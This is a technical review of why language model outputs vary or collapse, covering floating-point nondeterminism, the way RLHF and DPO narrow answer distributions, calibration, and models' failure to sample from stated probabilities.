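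*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled completions after each step of a model's reasoning to estimate the entropy of the final answer, and tested whether that entropy kept falling. Solutions in which it did were more accurate at all four temperatures, by 23 percentage points at 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1. The test used only 300 questions, so the differences between these figures may be noise.

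### Variation at temperature 0

Language models often give different replies to the same question even at temperature 0, where greedy decoding should make every reply identical. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. He got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

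The cause is rounding. Computing a logit involves adding many numbers, and the computer rounds the intermediate sums, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the order of the additions depends partly on the batch size. The same question can therefore get slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If the top two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one has the higher logit. All the later tokens depend on that choice, so the rest of the reply can differ too.

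A common explanation for the variation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this incomplete, and tests by He support that. When he repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last digit. When he rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical too. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies in a test with a smaller model.

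*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that the number and type of processors and the numerical precision can also change the outputs and accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding.

This is the clearest case for the fourth view, since the variation depends on how many other people are using the server. The variation still gives a little information about the model, because rounding can only change the outcome where two tokens are nearly tied. Such a tie can occur without any doubt about the facts. For example, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and both are correct.

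### What users can set and see

Users of commercial models often can't choose the decoding settings. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature, top-p and top-k as no longer supported for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. For both models, OpenRouter ignores these settings rather than rejecting the request, so researchers who ask for a temperature of 0.5 could get samples at a different temperature without noticing.

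OpenAI's models support different settings. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that newer reasoning models in particular may not support every setting. GPT-5 nano accepts only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message that a user posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. Some later models accept other temperatures if the user turns reasoning off. Reasoning models also do not support token probabilities, according to an error message quoted in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, although one user got some from GPT-5.1.

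With many commercial models, an outsider can only count answers sampled at the provider's settings. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, allow full control of those settings. Token probabilities can mislead even when an interface returns them. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* points out that they usually come from the raw logits, as if the temperature were 1, whatever temperature the user sampled at. Someone who samples at 0.5 and weights the answers by the reported probabilities is therefore weighting samples from one distribution by probabilities from another.

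### The case for temperature 1

Supporters of the other views can reply that temperature 1 is not an arbitrary choice. Sampling token by token at temperature 1, with no top-k or top-p, uses a base model's unmodified probabilities. Karan and Du explain that this draws texts from exactly the distribution the model learned.

The training loss also applies only to the distribution at temperature 1. If the capital-of-Australia probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 matched the training text perfectly, the KL divergence from the text to the samples would be zero at temperature 1, 0.19 nats at temperature 0.5 and 0.07 nats at temperature 2. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 when they found that base models were calibrated on questions answered directly. An observer who wants to know what training produced in a base model therefore has a good reason to use temperature 1, though this doesn't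 guarantee that the text matches the world or that a model told to simulate a coin will do so correctly.

The argument fails after post-training with rewards or preferences. Sampling at temperature 1 still draws from the model's own distribution, but that distribution no longer has to match any text.

Post-training can act somewhat like a lower temperature. Karan and Du sampled whole replies from base models, without further training, using a method that favours replies the model already gives high probability. The method repeatedly rewrites part of a reply and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability. On a set of maths problems, this came close to the accuracy of the same models after reinforcement learning, and on some other tasks it did better. This suggests that reinforcement learning partly works by concentrating probability on replies that were already likely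 under the base model, though it doesn't show that all post-training works this way.

A temperature of 1 is also no longer special once a model has been instruction-tuned. Lamb and colleagues fitted temperatures to instruction-tuned models and got values from 1.00 to 2.41, depending on the model, the dataset and the way of measuring confidence. When confidence was the share of samples that gave an answer, the fitted value for Qwen2.5 7B was 1.80 on TriviaQA and 2.41 on Natural Questions, while for Ministral 8B it was 1.18 and 1.70. Most of these models therefore put too much probability on their top answers at temperature 1, and no single higher setting would have corrected them all. A higher temperature also cannot restore diversity that training has removed.

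## How far post-training narrows the variation

Post-training can make a model's answers less varied by training it to imitate examples that are less varied than web text, or by rewarding some answers more than others. Both happen in practice, but the size of the effect differs greatly between models.

### How rewards concentrate the answers

Developers usually collect preferences by showing raters two replies and asking which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each reply y a score r(y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the share p of raters who prefer y to another reply y′ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

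r(y) − r(y′) = ln [p / (1 − p)]

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then raises the language model's average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model that it started as. If π is the new model's distribution over replies and π_ref is the reference model's, training maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. To find the best π, define

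π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same optimum.

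Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer one of them. The odds among raters are 1.5 to 1, so the difference in reward is ln 1.5. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the preferred answer's odds by exp(ln 1.5 / 0.1), or about 58. The model then gives that answer about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred the other. The entropy of its answers falls from 0.69 nats to 0.09.

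Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. These values raise the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the model gives the preferred answer at the optimum, again when the two answers start out equally likely.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
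|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The result also depends on the reference model's proportions. If it gave the preferred answer only 10% of the time, the same 60% of raters would raise that to 87% at β = 0.1. If the raters split evenly, the proportions would stay as they were, however lopsided. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this influence of the reference model an algorithmic bias, because it persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In extreme cases the trained model stops giving the minority's answer, which the paper calls preference collapse. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures of the same general type doesn't remove the bias.

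Some developers drop the KL penalty. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that maximising the average reward makes the answers less varied even when several are equally good. In their simplified model, training pushes each answer up by its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and the remaining 20% of answers are wrong. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.8 and each right answer has an advantage of 0.2. The push is then 0.10 for the more common right answer and 0.06 for the other, so the gap between them widens.

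The push weakens as the wrong answers disappear, and would be zero if every answer earned the same reward. Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty merely opposes this push. But the formula for π* implies that if training with a penalty reaches its optimum, equally rewarded answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Their argument therefore matters most for training without a penalty.

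### Typicality bias

Raters may favour the answers a model already gives most often. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that raters tend to prefer responses that base models give a higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. This typicality bias comes from the raters, so a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would learn it too.

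A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose it adds α ln π_ref(y) to the reward that a reply would otherwise get, r₀(y). The optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r₀(y)/β)

With α and β both at 0.1, this squares the reference model's probabilities, which has the same effect as applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole replies. Yet a developer would hardly notice the bias in the preference data, because with an α of 0.1, only 51.7% of raters prefer a reply that is twice as probable as an equally good alternative.

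*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) also cites Zhang and colleagues for the claim that typicality bias is a root cause of the narrowing. Its example is "Elara", a name that recurs in fiction by Google's Gemma models. The bias makes stories monotonous, and on factual questions it makes the most common answer even more common, whether or not that answer is right.

### Where in training the variation disappears

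The training data, as well as the method, seems to affect which stage removes most of the variation. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including maths, programming, stories and contested opinions. They measured diversity mainly by the average distance between outputs in a numerical representation of meaning.

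The comparison covers three lines of models built from the same base model. The Think line learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct line answers directly and learned from a wider mix of sources. The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

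| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of diversity in the Think line, probably because two teacher models write in a limited range of ways. DPO then had little left to remove. In the Instruct line, more diversity survived fine-tuning, and DPO removed much more than it did in the Think line. However, the Instruct line started its fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, so its 38% loss is a partial recovery from that model's 62% loss, and the two lines aren't a clean comparison.

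The effect of reinforcement learning on diversity varied by task, though it was small in these averages. On the GSM8K school maths problems, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of those problems, compared with 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning made the Think models' final answers so similar. When they suppressed the reasoning, accuracy fell on the harder tasks but diversity didn't recover. The narrowing therefore seems to come from the models' weights rather than the format of their replies.

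Distance between outputs can reflect differences other than variation in the final answers. Two solutions to a maths problem can reach the same number by different methods, which counts as diversity here but doesn't affect the entropy of the answers. A test of short factual replies comes closer to measuring variation in the answer distribution.

### Repeated answers on TruthfulQA

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten replies at temperature 1 to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, a dataset of popular misconceptions. The main model was a compressed version of Qwen3-14B. On 40% of the questions, all ten replies fell into a single group. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them must be 0.500.

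Token entropy, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over a single reply, detected errors slightly better. It can be high even when every sample gives the same answer. Its AUROC was 0.603 on the questions with only one group and 0.599 over all the questions, where the entropy of the groups reached 0.548. It takes almost no compute, but an AUROC of about 0.6 is too low to warn of errors reliably.

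Post-training seems to cause the repetition. On 200 of the questions, the sampled answers all fell into a single group 1.0% of the time for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% of the time for the post-trained version. This fits *The Alignment Paradox*, which found that semantic entropy is much worse at detecting errors after instruction tuning.

The 40% figure depends heavily on how Liu grouped the replies. The main method merges replies that share enough pairs of adjacent characters, so it measures similar wording rather than similar meaning. Grouping by closeness in a numerical representation of meaning raised the figure to 79%. Two-way entailment tests, which semantic entropy normally uses, produced single groups less often. On a set of 200 questions, they put all the replies in one group only 6% to 9% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the wording method.

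Reply length also affects the results. Liu capped most replies at 40 tokens. In a set of 50 questions, the share whose replies all fell into a single group dropped from 32% at that cap to 8% when replies could run to 200 tokens, partly because longer replies are less likely to share their wording. Post-training clearly made the model repeat itself more, but the share of questions on which it has only one answer could be well above or below 40%.

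### Differences between models

Other models repeated themselves far less than Qwen3-14B. The table shows the share of the 200 questions for which all ten replies fell into one group when sorted by wording. The last column covers the finished model, after DPO or other training by its developers.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | not available | 28.5% |
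| Llama 3.2 3B | – | – | 5.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | – | – | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

Preference training doesn't always narrow the answers much. Ten replies from Tulu 3's base model formed 9.46 groups on average, and ten from the finished model formed 9.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zephyr's average fell from 9.28 to 8.01.

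Both models' developers used DPO with β = 0.1, so the strength of the penalty can't explain the difference between them. Liu suggests that the likely reasons are the preference data and Tulu 3's final reinforcement learning stage. According to the formula, variation in answers would almost disappear at this β if raters consistently preferred one answer to a question. Either training stops well short of the optimum, or the preferences in the data are mostly about something other than which answer a reply gives.

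The gap between Mistral and Qwen is less convincing, because Mistral may have phrased the same answer in more ways. When grouped by wording, Mistral's replies formed a single group on only 1.0% of questions, the same as the Qwen base model's. When grouped by meaning, they formed a single group on 78% of a subset of 50 questions, close to Qwen's 79% on the full set. But a slightly stricter threshold for counting two replies as the same reduced the 78% to 14%. These results show large differences in how much the models vary their wording, but they are weaker evidence about how much the models vary their answers.

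### Calibration across the stages

Repeating an answer is a problem only if the model does so more often than its accuracy justifies. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this for three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, which covers supervised fine-tuning but not DPO.

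Zephyr 7B comes from the same line of models, and DPO reduced its number of groups only from 8.63 to 8.01 on Liu's questions. So DPO may harm a model's calibration without making its replies look uniform, although the two tests used different questions and different copies of the models.

It is hard to tell how far this applies to the largest current models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which did, for the finding that post-training can harm calibration even as accuracy improves.

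### Default views and the ability to take another

A model that always gives the same answer to a neutral question may still be able to give a different one when asked. In experiments from October 2026, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether post-training removes that ability too (*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, 2026). They used questions about everyday decisions at work, in the family and elsewhere. Each question had two reasonable answers that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism.

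Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, and tested them on new questions throughout training. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions within a small fraction of their first pass through the data. The researchers call this default collapse. It also appeared with RLHF and DPO, on topics that the training had left out, and when the models answered in their own words.

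At first, the models could take either side when prompted to. This ability declined during training, and declined more when the KL penalty was weaker. By the end of training, Llama 3.1 gave the favoured answer almost regardless of which side it was prompted to take.

The models seem to have lost steerability mainly because they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view, rather than because they refused to give it. When Dierking and colleagues gave the final Llama 3.1 models a little extra training on matching answers to views, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%. The models still mostly favoured the trained side by default. Some of the recovery may have come from the similar wording of the extra training prompts and the steering prompts.

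These experiments were deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues don't present them as a description of commercial models. But they do show how little we can learn from a uniform set of samples. The models' answers to a neutral question look the same early and late in training, but only the early models can still argue for the other side.

### Fine-tuning that restores variation

Supervised fine-tuning can also widen a distribution that is too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues measure this with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent samples match:

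C(p) = Σ p(a)²

The measure is the model's collision probability divided by that of the target, the distribution the model is supposed to learn. A ratio above 1 means the model varies too little, and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much. For the bag with seven red marbles and three blue ones, the target's collision probability is 0.58. A model that says red 90% of the time has a ratio of 1.41, and one that says red half the time has a ratio of 0.86. Like entropy, the measure doesn't depend on which answer has which probability, so a model that says red 30% of the time gets a perfect ratio of 1.

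Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers varied far too little. With enough training examples, all four models' ratios came close to 1. On programming problems, where the target was the range of programs that people had written, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

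A theorem explains why this should happen. For any target p and model q,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the KL divergence on the right. If it falls to 0.01 nats, for example, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. The theorem doesn't cover how much data this takes. With too little data, the error can go in either direction. Skobelev and colleagues confirmed this by training thousands of tiny models on artificial languages whose exact probabilities they knew.

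This need not conflict with the 62% loss that Karouzos and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning, because the training targets were different. Fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety of its examples, so the method alone doesn't determine whether variation rises or falls. Answers from thousands of survey respondents vary much more than reasoning from two teacher models. In the experiments of Dierking and colleagues, every training question had exactly one approved answer, so the target had no variety.

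### Removing errors and hiding ignorance

Post-training can improve a model's answers while making them less varied, because it can remove errors. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the narrowing came from removing errors by comparing the fall in diversity among all outputs with the fall among correct outputs, on six tasks with checkable answers. If diversity falls only because wrong outputs disappear, the correct ones should be as varied as before.

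The share of the fall in variation that remained among correct outputs depended on the task. It was less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so post-training had mostly removed errors there. It was 38% on MBPP, another programming set, and 57% to 64% on maths. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, it was 83%, so most of the variation lost there consisted of valid alternatives.

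Narrowing also changes how much repeated sampling helps. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems with a single answer, and a majority vote among 16 samples raised its accuracy by 24 points. The Think model solved 93% and gained only 0.4 points from voting. On TruthfulQA, voting was less accurate than a single greedy answer for every model, because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was designed to test for.

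Post-training can make a model more accurate while making its ignorance harder to detect. Suppose a calibrated model is asked 100 factual questions with two possible answers each. For each question, it gives its leading answer in 60% of samples, and that answer is right on 60 of the questions. If training raises the leading answer's share to 98% on every question without changing which answer leads, the sampled answers will be right more often, but they will vary too little to show that the leading answer is wrong on 40 of the questions.

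| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the leading answer | 60% | 98% |
| Questions on which the leading answer is right | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that one sampled answer is right | 52% | 60% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Average loss (nats) | 0.67 | 1.58 |

A user who asks once is now more likely to get a right answer, because the model nearly always gives its best guess. But the model has no more information than before, and its samples now vary too little to show that the answer is a guess. A right-or-wrong reward encourages this change, since it averages 0.52 for the original model and 0.60 for the narrower one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a related point by Kalai and colleagues, that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer and so encourage models to guess.

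Disagreement among raters raises a similar problem. When 40% of raters disagree with the majority, a model that always gives the majority's choice corrects their mistakes if they were careless, but leaves out a legitimate view if they have different tastes or values. The formula for π* gives the same result in both cases. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in one widely used preference dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. With such data, some narrowing is probably good.

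The case for keeping variety is stronger where people disagree. In the Think line, diversity fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, but the model's outputs there still tended to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of opinions or incoherence.

### Training towards a chosen distribution

Several methods try to keep the benefits of reward training without its narrowing. Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It equals the cross-entropy between the new model and the reference model minus the new model's entropy, so it both favours replies that the reference model considers likely and rewards variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight:

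E[r(y)] + α H(π) − β × cross-entropy(π, π_ref)

For the two replies in a comparison, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

where p is the share of raters who prefer y. Setting α equal to β gives back ordinary RLHF. In the earlier example, with 60% of raters on one side and β = 0.1, the model gives the preferred answer 98% of the time when α is 0.1, 88% when α is 0.2, and 60% when α is 1. At that last setting, its answers match the raters exactly.

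Setting α = 1 to get exact proportions can make the replies worse. With β = 0.1, the formula then raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 0.1. A garbled reply that was a thousand times less likely than a good one under the reference model would become only half as likely, unless it also had a lower reward. Slocum and colleagues found that the method works best between the two extremes and that quality starts to fall when α is large, though raising the ordinary temperature lowered quality more. When they asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, a DPO model kept naming her Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but one story turned into fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning produced varied stories that were still readable.

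Sinha and colleagues change the reward instead. They divide each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, so that common answers are no longer reinforced more just for being common. In their simplified model, the answers end up in proportion to their rewards, so the two right answers that started at 50% and 30% would finish at 50% each. They tested this on a grid with several equally good end points, where the correct distribution is known. In two dimensions, standard training reached only one end point, while their method reached them all and reduced the distance to the correct distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

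With both of these methods, the proportions follow from the raters' preferences or the rewards. Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer choose them. The developer specifies a target q, such as 60% individualist and 40% collectivist replies, and training maximises the usual objective while keeping the model's mix of views close to q. They prove that the best solution changes only how often each view appears. Among replies that express the same view, the proportions stay as RLHF would have them. The mix itself is a compromise:

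share of a view ∝ (its share under RLHF)^(1 − a) × (its target share)^a

where a runs from 0 to 1 as the constraint becomes stricter. If RLHF alone would give 98% and 2% and the target is 60% and 40%, setting a to 0.5 still leaves the majority view at 90%. It takes an a of 0.9 to bring it down to 68%.

Estimating the mix of views separately for every prompt would take too many samples, so Dierking and colleagues pool the replies to all prompts about the same value. In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this moved the mix closer to its target while training still increased the reward. They argue that the overall mix is what matters to users. But a model could meet a pooled target by always giving the individualist answer to 60% of the questions and the collectivist answer to the rest, in which case its answers to any single question would not vary.

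## Whether models can sample events with known chances

When a model's answers to a factual question vary, it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from ignorance. Stating the chance in the prompt rules ignorance out. If a model is told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and is asked for one toss, it doesn't need to know anything else about the coin. Any mismatch between how often it answers heads and the stated 70% must come from the way it turns a distribution into samples.

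The frequencies of models' sampled answers commonly differ from the known chances, often by a large margin. *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) concluded that models could understand probability distributions but were poor at sampling from them.

### Coins and favourite numbers

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. They asked for one draw in each of 200 separate calls, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the two probabilities, it switched to B, so the instruction did affect its answers. When they asked it to write out the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Its draws had zero entropy, while the distribution it described has an entropy of 0.611 nats.

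A model's answers can also vary too much. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Its answers would usually be wrong, and they would vary about twenty times too much, since the coin's entropy is about 0.03 nats and the model's was 0.63. In five of the six families of distribution they tested, the same model correctly stated the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time. The prompts contained this information, so the result shows only that the model could read the instructions.

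Models also pick some numbers much more often than others when asked to choose at random. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make each of three random choices 200 times. It picked 42 in 78% of its choices from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of its choices from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of its coin tosses. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

These habits depend on details unrelated to the stated chances. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models asked to toss a coin give nearly even results in one language and almost the same result every time in another. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that reordering five options in the prompt changed which ones a model preferred. The biases also differ between models, and *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes tools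 that use them to identify which model wrote a sequence.

### The size of the mismatch

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far a model's distribution p is from a target q:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for two distributions with no outcome in common. For a coin, it is the difference between the two probabilities of heads, so the small model's TV was 0.678 − 0.005 = 0.673. Unlike entropy, TV detects a model that varies by the right amount but favours the wrong outcome.

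Jang and colleagues measured the average TV on five simple targets, including a fair coin and a uniform choice from 1 to 5.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Post-training made all three worse on average, which fits the narrowing it causes elsewhere. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released every stage, the average TV rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More training isn't in itself the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained much further on code had a TV of only 0.17. The one clear exception was a 70/30 choice, where the instruction-tuned Llama was almost exactly right (0.02) and its base model was further off (0.15).

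Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked for a random digit and read the probabilities directly. Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%, while its base model gave each digit between 5% and 14%. Base models are still unreliable samplers. All three in the table had a TV of at least 0.30 on both five-option targets with unequal probabilities.

### Why temperature doesn't fix it

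Raising the temperature cannot always correct a model that only answers A. On some of the targets that Jang and colleagues tested, the logit of GPT-4o's most likely answer was at least 14 higher than the next. Getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 takes a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

No temperature would make the small model's answers match the coin that almost never lands heads, because changing the temperature can't change which of two single-token answers is more likely. The model gave heads the higher probability, so a lower temperature would raise the share of heads towards 100%, and a higher one would reduce it towards 50% but never below.

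Arabi and colleagues tested this on 100 targets from five other families of distribution. Even a perfect sampler misses the target slightly in a limited number of draws. Ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, have an average TV of 0.12 from the true distribution. They therefore subtracted the TV that a perfect sampler would have and called the rest excess TV. The untrained model's median excess TV was 0.589. The best method without training was to choose the best temperature for each target, which requires knowing the target. It reduced the median by 19%, to 0.478. Larger untrained models did no better than the small one.

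Asking the small model to write out a list of outcomes with probabilities didn't help much either. The lists had a median TV of 0.71, about as wrong as its draws. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's written distributions were on average 0.03 from their targets, compared with 0.52 for its draws. The two models' results probably differ because both the models and the tasks were different. GPT-4o had to repeat a few probabilities from the prompt, while the small model often had to calculate them from a formula.

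### Training a model to match the stated chances

Reinforcement learning normally rewards each answer separately, but a single coin toss can't be right or wrong, since only a group of tosses can have too many heads. Arabi and colleagues started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that draws a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every toss receives the score of the whole group, none scores above average and the model learns nothing.

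Their solution, the witness advantage, compares each draw with the others in its group. If draw i has outcome xᵢ, its reward is

Aᵢ = 2 × [q(xᵢ) − share of the other draws with outcome xᵢ]

Suppose the target probability of heads is 0.005, and a group of 64 tosses contains 43 heads and 21 tails. For each head, 42 of the other 63 tosses are also heads, so its reward is 2 × (0.005 − 0.667) = −1.32. For each tail, 20 of the other 63 are also tails, so its reward is 2 × (0.995 − 0.317) = 1.36. Training therefore makes tails more likely. Arabi and colleagues prove that, on average, these rewards push the model towards the lowest value of Σ (p(x) − q(x))², the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target probabilities. This sum is zero only when the model matches the target. Subtracting the group's average reward adds a small bias, which shrinks as the group grows.

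The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. If the method rewarded only the direction of the mismatch, training with groups of 64 samples would push the probability of an outcome with a 0.1% target up to about 1.1%.

About one hour of training on a single graphics processor reduced the small model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041. This is a large improvement, but 0.041 is still eight times the stated chance. The table shows results on the 100 targets from families not used in training. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction-following.

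| Method | Median excess TV | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58% | 51% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58% | 51% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48% | 28% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58% | 53% |

The method removed 36% of the excess here, compared with 67% on new parameters within most of the families it had trained on and 79% on most of the training targets. The model seems to have learned partly to follow stated probabilities in general and partly to handle particular distributions. Supervised training did better than the witness advantage on new parameters, but it badly damaged the model's other abilities.

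In a separate run, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on draws from urns and on stated survey results. This removed 80% to 92% of the excess on new prompts of the same types, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points. All the training used one model with 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a much larger one.

### Separate calls and long lists

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions at temperature 1. They collected 1,000 draws from each distribution twice, once through 1,000 separate calls and once as a list in a single reply. A model passed if a statistical test found no significant difference between its draws and the target distribution. A perfect sampler would pass about 99% of the time.

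When each sample came from a separate call, ten of the eleven models failed the test for all 15 distributions, and the other passed for one. When a model gave its samples in a single list, the best model passed for six distributions and the median model for one.

Pass rates are a strict measure because 1,000 draws are enough to reveal small errors. But the errors were large when each draw came from a separate call. On a yes-or-no event with a 70% chance, eight of the models were off by 27 to 32 percentage points. Most of them probably always gave the likelier outcome, which would put them off by about 30 points. When the models gave their draws in a single list, the errors on the same event were between 0 and 16 points.

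When a model writes a list of draws, the earlier draws are in its context, so it can adjust later ones to correct the balance. It can't do this across separate calls. The adjustment brings the proportions closer to the known chances, but it doesn't make the draws random. Gu and colleagues found that some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists repeated every ten values. Separate calls are the relevant case here because methods such as semantic entropy sample each answer without showing the model the others.

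To show how the bias could matter in practice, Gu and colleagues also told models to act as a security guard who inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker can't predict the choice. An attacker would succeed 75% of the time against a truly random guard, but 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro by learning which server it inspects least and choosing that one.

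### Where the randomness can come from

Models seem to have trouble making a random choice rather than doing the arithmetic. When Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, larger models correctly converted it into a draw from the target distribution. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for a uniform digit, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for a bell curve. When the models had to make up the starting number themselves, their draws were biased again.

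Letting a model run code to draw the samples can also fail. In one test, the software environment apparently started every run from the same seed, the number that determines a random generator's output, so the draws were not random until the models were prompted to set a new seed.

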